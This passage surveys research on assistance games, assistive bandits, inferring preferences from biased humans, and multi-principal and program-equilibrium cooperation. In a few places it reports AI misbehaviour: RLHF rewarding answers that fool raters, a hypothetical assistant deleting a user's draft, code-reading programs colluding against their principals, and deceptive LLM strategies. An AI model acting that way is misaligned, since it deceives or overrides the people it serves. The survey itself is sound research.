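Malik and colleagues ran a small study, described in an appendix, with twelve people aged 18 to 25. Ten were men, and ten had a technical background. Each participant worked with two virtual robots, one using the CIRL solution and the other using IRL. The robot moved first, and each player could prepare one ingredient in each of two rounds, so the participant could not finish a recipe alone. Participants cooked four times with each robot, once each with two, three, four and five possible recipes. Each time, the experimenters picked the recipe at random and told the participant to make it. They varied which robot came first.

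They also told participants which robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

The main measure was whether the pair made the right recipe. Across all attempts, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two robots performed about equally with two, three or four recipes. With five, the CIRL robot did significantly better, although each robot had only twelve attempts at that level. In questionnaires, participants rated the CIRL robot higher for fluency, contribution, trust, capability and predictability. Nine of the twelve participants found it easier to work with, and ten preferred it.

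The ratings are hard to interpret because participants were told that one robot was a student and the other only observed, and this alone may have changed how they judged the robots. The instructions also invited people to teach one of the robots, so the study cannot show that they would do it unprompted. Many participants said that they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one said that she always chose ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes fastest, which hints that people might teach without being asked. Malik and colleagues call the evidence "strong" in the appendix, but their description of the study in the main text as "very preliminary" fits better.

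### Helping someone who is still finding out what she likes

The humans in all these games know exactly what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied people who are still learning their own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. With each pull, the player earns a reward and learns something about that arm. Regret is how much less she earns than she would have by always pulling the best arm.

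In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot sees her request and pulls either that arm or another one.
3. The human sees which arm it pulled and what she received. The robot never sees the reward.

Suppose a robot brings drinks to someone who is new to tea and coffee. If she already knew which she liked and made only random mistakes when asking, the robot could always bring the drink she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues proved that its total expected regret would then stay finite however long the game lasted. The same robot can fail when she is still learning what she likes. If she always asks for the drink with the best record so far and her first coffee is bad, she goes back to tea, the robot keeps bringing tea, and neither discovers that she prefers coffee.

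A better robot would sometimes bring coffee without being asked. Chan and colleagues proved that if the human asks most often for the arm with the best average reward so far, a robot can guarantee that the average regret per round approaches zero. It does this by trying every arm on its own initiative, less and less often, and otherwise choosing the arm she has requested most.

The most surprising theorem in "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" is about a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. The human asks for the same arm again if it has just paid out, and otherwise asks for a different one at random. This is a poor way to play alone, because she abandons even the best arm every time it fails, and her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But if each pull either pays or does not, the robot can infer from her next request whether the last pull paid. It then knows everything that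 a skilled solo player would know, and the pair can do as well as the best possible player. More sensible behaviour can reveal less. For example, someone who has enjoyed thirty cups of coffee will probably order another after one bad cup, so the robot doesn't learn that the cup was bad.

Chan and colleagues also proved that for the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the human's requests must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and a 10% chance of error, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

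In the simulations, a neural network learned to assist programmed humans over 50 rounds with four arms. With its help, humans who followed the win-stay-lose-shift strategy had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. The next table gives the average change in total reward when the robot knew how the human was learning, and when it wrongly assumed that she already knew the best arm.

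| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks arms in proportion to their chance of being best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that could turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

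The robot could have matched the near-optimal human by copying her, so the small loss in that row came from imperfect training. Four of the five humans were worse off with a robot that ignored their learning than with no robot.

The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift also depends on the robot's power to overrule requests. When the two players took turns, the human's uninformed switches were carried out and reduced her reward, which made the strategy less attractive. Chan and colleagues used simple programmed humans instead of human participants, and they call that simplicity a major limitation. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), added human policies that avoid risk.

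### From a few recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

*AssistanceZero* reports that no assistance game before 2025 had more than about 20 possible goals. In that paper, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, moved to a larger game in the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person sees the plan. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct change earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

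Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. They weren't given the plan and got most blocks wrong at first, so they learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw's team separated prediction from action by using a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next moves, then choosing an action with a search through possible futures adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. With a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant, and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

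The team also compared eight models of the human against recordings of real players. Models that simply pursued reward predicted people's moves poorly, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, the noisy rationality assumed of the person in the 2017 kitchen task. One of these reward-seeking models finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The team chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players.

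Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that had learned to imitate a human expert, and with an actual expert. They rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, this assistant would often remove the others.

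None of this comes with a guarantee of good performance. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do, for simple games that repeat over many rounds, provided the human also follows an algorithm. The guarantee limits how far the average reward per round can fall below 63% of the best possible. This maximum shortfall shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code in advance.

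### Why chatbots learned from ratings

By the time researchers applied assistance games to Minecraft, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had long been the standard way to train chatbots. RLHF is much less demanding to design. A person outside the task judges which of two answers is better, so the system doesn't have to predict how she will respond or plan under uncertainty about her goals. Assistance games require both, and *AssistanceZero* attributes their neglect to these requirements, which most researchers thought impossible to meet in complex settings.

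*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing assistance games assume a fixed goal from a known list. In conversation, a shopper may start by asking for cake ingredients, narrow the request to a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that the cake must not contain dairy.

RLHF also has drawbacks. Because people usually rate one response at a time, training gives a model little reason to ask a clarifying question, and it can reward an answer that merely fools the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user actually wanted by the end of the conversation. This is a good argument for assistance games in principle, but the Minecraft study did not test it. The comparison assistant had been through only the first stage of chatbot training, imitating an expert, because raters would struggle to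 judge a single step to the left or a single block.

More recent work keeps the game but has language models do the inference. Ma and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, replace θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary English, which a language model proposes, prunes and ranks. They don't claim that the result is guaranteed to be optimal. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a similar approach to decide when an assistant should ask a question.

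Suppose an assistant thinks one reading of a request is 60% likely and another is 40% likely. The right action is worth 10 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 2. Asking is worth 8 and guessing is worth 6, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong guess with a loss of only 3, guessing is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, and the assistant should guess. On a set of household tasks, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

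Language models played the users in those tests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that such simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones, because they are more predictable and cooperative and write more tidily. *AssistanceZero* proposes training chatbots through assistance games with the same kind of simulated user, possibly refined on real conversations. This approach would still face the old difficulty of modelling the human.

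In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues, including Dragan, trained a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants. The method doesn't infer the user's goal, and it needs only existing text for training, without ratings. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

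## 2018–2019: learning preferences from people who make mistakes

Most of the methods described so far assume that people are noisily rational. People also make systematic errors. To account for these, a method could try to learn a better model of people's behaviour from data, along with the reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They did this work at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, not for the centre.

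### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

Suppose the owner of the four-room flat crosses the white rug on every trip to the kitchen. Each of these pairs predicts that perfectly:

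| Planner | Reward | What she seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: always takes the best action | R, which gives 1 for crossing the rug | To cross the rug |
| Perverse: always takes the worst action | −R, which takes away 1 for crossing it | To keep off the rug |
| Indifferent: crosses the rug whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |

Her friends might say instead that she dislikes dirtying the rug but crosses it out of habit. Nothing in her behaviour favours their explanation. If she were perfectly rational, an observer could narrow down her possible rewards by watching her in many environments. That doesn't help here, because even a complete record of what she would do in every situation would fit all the pairs. A robot that picks one pair and maximises its reward cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

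A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argued in three steps that this fails:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "give 1 point for whatever the policy does". They are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
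3. The true pair needs much more. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would contain a great many such details.

They proved the first two steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argued for the third only informally and label it a conjecture. They also proved, without relying on that conjecture, that reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

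Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation cannot supply. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some such assumptions.

### Learning the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the theorem and tested how well a machine could learn people's biases given a few assumptions. They give the example of a graduate student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A machine that models her as noisily rational can't infer that she underestimated the work. A wrong theory of her bias could be worse. If the machine models her as overvaluing immediate pleasure, it may infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft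 so that she can write it again.

Their main assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the perverse planner, so they also assumed either that the robot knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Gradient descent can adjust the network to fit known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit a trained network. In the version with known rewards, the algorithm trained the network on 7,000 policies and their rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more policies. In the version that assumed near-optimality, the algorithm first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network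 and the rewards together.

All the demonstrators were simulated, and they moved around 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal and one looked only a few steps ahead. Two misjudged the risk of slipping, in opposite directions. The last two overvalued immediate rewards, and only one of these foresaw the temptation and planned a route around it. Shah and colleagues tested each demonstrator with and without Boltzmann noise. They then measured how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

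| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, person assumed near-optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, nothing learned | 96% | 48% | 72% |

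Learning the planner did slightly better on average than either fixed assumption. A robot that knew whether the person was noisy could have picked the better fixed assumption each time and averaged 86%. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm earned 98%, while the two learned planners earned 87% and 88%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. That holds for demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner earned only 9% when the otherwise optimal demonstrator acted noisily.

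The theorem rules out inferring rewards without assumptions, and no experiment could refute it. This experiment tested whether particular assumptions were enough in practice, and for these demonstrators they mostly were. When the network did not start out imitating an optimal agent, and so lacked such an assumption, the rewards it inferred earned about 3% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps better than the version with the assumption, by 72% to 64%. It could predict the demonstrator's behavior without having learned the reward behind it, which the theorem shows can happen.

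The experiment could not show that the assumptions are true of people, because the researchers had programmed the demonstrators to plan the same way on every map. They acknowledged that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Assuming that someone is close to optimal is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for. The final version of their paper describes an anonymous submission with the same design as "a promising first try". In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still called learning a model of human biases "an ambitious approach".

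### Mistaken beliefs about a machine

A narrower assumption is that people plan well but misunderstand the device they are using. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, give the example of a driver who skids on an icy road. Her actions would have been sensible if the road had behaved as she expected. In their model, she is noisily rational, but the value of an action depends on what she expects it to do:

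Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The average is over the next states s′ that she expects, which may not be the ones that follow. Ordinary IRL assumes that her expectations are correct and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues had people do practice tasks with a known R and solved for their expectations instead. The machine can then use those expectations to infer what a person is trying to do in a new task.

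The algorithm needs several practice tasks with different targets, because in a single task, a person who believed that every button led straight to the target might press any of them. In simulations, the algorithm recovered the beliefs of a user who ignored inertia. In a grid world where a simulated user had the controls mixed up, standard IRL failed to learn the reward, but it succeeded once it had the inferred beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did much worse, which Reddy and colleagues linked to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

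They then asked twelve people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Most players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their moves would have made more sense in a slower game, so the algorithm inferred that they expected one. The assistant calculated where each move would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the move that would come closest to that result in the real game.

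Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. With it, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). They also made 84 control changes a minute, up from 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The inferred beliefs were clearly useful, but the study doesn't prove that players held them. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study didn't compare it with an assistant that simply slowed the craft down. Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated users. In the continuous tasks, their models of people's beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers, and the researchers expected larger models to need better ways of ruling out false explanations.

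### Starting from psychology

Psychologists have studied systematic errors for decades, and *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) used their theories to train neural networks. Griffiths and Russell were co-authors. The networks predicted what proportion of people would choose one gamble over another. For example, most people prefer a certain $0 to an even chance of winning or losing $100, although both are worth $0 on average.

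Experiments with people are usually too small to train a neural network from scratch. Bourgin and colleagues therefore began with BEAST, a psychological model that combines each gamble's average payoff with four common tendencies, such as assuming the worst and avoiding immediate regret. They ran BEAST on about 100,000 invented problems of the type used in a 2015 prediction competition, and 85,000 of the type used in 2018. They trained networks to reproduce its answers, then adjusted them slightly using real human choices. The competitions had only 90 and 210 problems. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by 100:

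| Method | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained only on human choices | 7.39 | not reported |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human choices | 0.53 | 0.48 |

An error of 7.39 means that predictions were typically off by about 27 percentage points, and an error of 0.53 by about 7.

Bourgin and colleagues also collected a much larger dataset, with 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training data, the network that had learned from BEAST had an error of 1.6, and one that had not had an error of 3.9. With all the training data, the errors were 0.945 and 0.947. The theory therefore made up for a lack of data, but was almost unnecessary when the dataset was large enough.

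This is the strongest evidence about real people in this line of work, but it only concerns predicting their choices. The payoffs were amounts of money shown on the screen, so the network never had to infer what anyone wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even perfect predictions of people's choices would not be enough to infer what they want.

### When nobody is teaching

The cooking robots of 2017 and 2018 could learn faster by assuming that people chose their actions partly to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when this assumption is wrong. Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere (a literal human) uses each surface half the time. A person who is teaching the robot (a pedagogic human) always walks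 on the grass, to show that it is allowed.

Now the robot sees someone on the pavement. If it began with even odds and takes her literally, it becomes two-thirds confident that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain. When she is a literal human and the grass is allowed, a robot that assumes she is teaching will be wrongly certain half the time that the grass is forbidden.

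Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and the pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the robots that expect each of them, and U for the payoff that the human and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The middle one holds because a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't trying to teach it. The last holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal human. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal human for a teacher, so the literal robot is the better choice for a designer who wants the best worst case. The theorem does not show which robot is better on average, since that depends on how many people teach and how much the robot gains when they do.

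They tested this on demonstrations that 60 people had given in the *Showing versus Doing* experiment. Participants crossed a grid whose three colours of tile could each be safe or dangerous. Some earned points only for their own route, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. Each robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. Under the theorem, it should have done no better.

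One reason is that people taught in different ways, or not at all. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the robot that expected teaching lost ten percentage points of accuracy, falling to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching was still more accurate than the literal robot in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

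Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's behaviour much better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan showed with a small example that a better predictor can even make inference worse. In a cooking version of the example, three people want soup and six want salad. Two of the soup-makers pick up a pot and one picks up tomatoes. Two of the salad-makers pick up tomatoes and four pick up spinach.

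One model has these proportions right. Another wrongly puts the share of salad-makers who pick up tomatoes at two-thirds. A robot using either model starts with even odds on soup and salad. When someone picks up tomatoes, the accurate model leaves the probability of salad at 50%, while the inaccurate one raises it to two-thirds, and two out of three people who pick up tomatoes are in fact making salad. Over all nine people, the inaccurate model gives the true goals a higher probability, 4/27 compared with 1/8, because its error makes up for the robot's wrong starting odds. If the robot started with the correct odds, with salad twice as likely as soup, the accurate model would do better.

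### How small errors in the model spread

Researchers will never have a perfect model of human behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The practical question is therefore whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

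Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, gave a mostly hopeful answer. They proved that a tiny bias can cause a very large error if an adversary designs it around the actions the robot observes. But under an assumption called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average gap between true and assumed behaviour, where c is a positive constant. Roughly, the assumption means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch. This assumption fails in some simple navigation problems.

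In their experiments, a better human model led to a better inferred reward. This was also true in Lunar Lander, where they used a model based on ten people's play. They improved that model by mixing in more of the people's actual behaviour, so they did not test other ways a model might be nearly right.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two rank policies, because reward functions can assign nearly equal values but rank policies in opposite orders. By this measure, they proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including the noisily rational one, guarantees that a small error about behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

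In the flat example, with β = 1, someone who minds the rug by 0.01 takes the laundry route 50.25% of the time, and someone who likes it by 0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. That reversal would hardly matter for someone who cares so little, but a very erratic person who cares a great deal behaves the same way.

The noisily rational model also tolerates no error in the discount factor. Suppose a reward function rewards someone for entering a room and penalises her for leaving it. If the reward and penalty cancel out at the discount factor the robot assumes, they have no effect on the behaviour it predicts, however large they are. If her real discount factor is even slightly different, they no longer cancel out and can outweigh everything else in the reward function. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for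 errors about the effects of actions, the type of mistake Reddy and colleagues studied.

Hong and colleagues had proved that, for short-sighted people, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assumed that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the cancelling payments. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice. But their theorems concern the worst case among a very wide range of rewards, and they accept that a narrower range might avoid the problem if it still contained the true reward. Milli's obedience study had already shown how a robot can go wrong when it considers too narrow a range of rewards.

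As in the obedience study, errors about β do much less damage, because they only rescale the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a related result for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their goal or noisier than the robot assumes. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy based on the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual error from limited data.

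A person's bias can even help a robot learn her preferences, if the robot knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever reward she prefers, so the robot learns nothing about her preference from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that must estimate the hidden state of the world before it can interpret people's comparisons. In a simulation, extra comparisons reduced the random error but not the error caused by a fixed mistake in those estimates. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports that adjusting β for ratings that look biased improves the learned reward even when the bias detector, a language model, is imperfect. The paper also warns of paternalism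 when such a model overrides what people explicitly say.

Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from data used to train chatbots, the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

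## 2017–2019: several people, several machines

Nearly all the centre's early models have one human and one robot. But a couple may share a household robot, and a very powerful system may have to serve several companies or countries that disagree. The usual starting point for such cases is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off. If everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

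### One robot with two owners

In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell asked what happens when a machine's owners also disagree about the facts. Their approach became known as negotiable reinforcement learning.

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot will cut a cake tomorrow. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%, but neither cares about the weather itself. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it rains and to Bob when it doesn't, each expects 0.8 × 30 = 24. Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the weather.

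A robot with fixed weights can't carry out that plan, because rain changes nothing in the sum it maximises. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal robot must adjust the weights as it observes the world:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what happened

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.8 and 0.2, which changes the best way to cut the cake:

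| Decision | Weighted value at 1 to 1 | Weighted value at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 24 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 6 |

The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to evaluate how well an action would serve that person, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of whose beliefs are correct.

The proof uses only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra. The robot can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer Alice and Bob form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal point in that set maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. A planner would maximise the same sum if a hidden coin toss had decided whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or as Bob believes and only his counts. The weights are the probabilities of the two results, and the planner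 updates them by Bayes' rule. If Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays fixed and Harsanyi's theorem follows as a special case.

The result may look unfair. If Alice and Bob repeat their forecasts every day, five rainy days in a row change the ratio to 1,024 to 1. Bob then has almost no influence, even over decisions unrelated to the weather, though Alice's better forecasts don't make her needier or more deserving. The benefit of the bet may also be an illusion, since both want it only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of rain. If the real chance is 50%, each can expect only 15 from the bet, less than the 20 from splitting the cake.

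The best defence of the rule is that both owners would choose it in advance. This defence works only if the loser still accepts the rule afterwards, a condition that Critch and Russell mention. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Their theorem does not specify the starting weights, so it cannot determine how to divide initial influence fairly.

Critch's main motive was to prevent arms races. Two countries that cannot agree on how to share a powerful AI system may each hurry to build their own, leaving less time to make it safe. The paper recommends studying bargainers who can partly detect each other's intentions. Critch had already studied an extreme case, in which each side is a program that can read the other's source code.

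### Programs that look for proofs about each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who know nothing about each other's reasoning both defect and get 0.

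Programs that can read each other's code can also use it to decide whether to cooperate. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so even an extra space in the copy would make it defect. A 2014 paper by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proposed FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch (2016) analysed programs that search only proofs of limited length. The bounded FairBot checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate.

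Two copies of this program cooperate if k is large enough, even though they seem to face an endless regress. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

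The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Leaving out the length limit for now, the argument for the two programs goes like this:

1. The code shows that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate.
2. Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, the programs will cooperate."
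3. Suppose L has a proof. The proof system can then verify that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof that the programs will cooperate.
4. By step 1, they do cooperate. So if L has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is exactly what L states.
5. This reasoning is itself a proof of L. Therefore L has a proof, and the programs cooperate.

There is no regress because neither program has to work through the other's reasoning about its own reasoning. Each needs to find only one proof, which the self-referring sentence keeps finite.

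Critch showed that the argument still works when proofs have a length limit. All the proofs that the programs need must fit within k characters, even though some of them mention k. Writing k takes only as many characters as it has digits, so there is enough room when k is large.

The program is also safe from exploitation, since it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will. It cooperates with copies of itself and with any other program that reliably cooperates when its opponent's cooperation is easy to verify.

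The work began at MIRI, where Critch wrote a preprint in February 2016, six months before the centre opened. The peer-reviewed version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), appeared in April 2019, about a year after Critch became a research scientist at the centre. The journal lists Critch's affiliation as MIRI.

The 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues studies a mirror-image program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier. The paper also suggests that if two organisations have inspected each other, and each has a policy of cooperating once it is confident that the other will, a signed prediction that both will cooperate could cause them to do so.

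The three researchers conjectured that when the original program meets its mirror image, the original defects and the mirror image cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this for a specific proof system, with any limit on proof length, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices, and since the original can't be exploited, it is the one that defects.

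Duclaux and colleagues also refuted one of the 2022 paper's examples, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". In the example, this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, but with a large enough limit it actually defects against everyone. A proof that the program will defect makes the "if" part false and the whole statement true, which leads the program to defect. The team checked its results in the proof language Lean, including the bounded version of Löb's theorem. It also replaced an assumption about how efficiently the system can check proofs with a theorem.

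Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how large k has to be as an open problem. Levine also warns that programs able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for. Other researchers have replaced formal proofs with language models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models write programs for games of this kind, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. Approximate interpretation is more practical than proof search but lacks the theorem's guarantee against exploitation.

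### Contracts that cannot cover everything

People usually cooperate by relying on contracts, laws and customs rather than proofs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Gillian Hadfield, the second author, is a scholar of law and economics.

A complete contract would specify what the worker should do, and for what reward, in every possible situation, but no real contract does. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, a court could not verify some facts, or they expect to renegotiate. Designers of reward functions leave gaps for similar reasons, including unsolved learning problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield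 concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

Economists have worked out what to do when a contract can reward only part of a job. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, if a designer can reliably reward a self-driving car for speed but not for being considerate to other drivers, it may be best to weaken the reward for speed.

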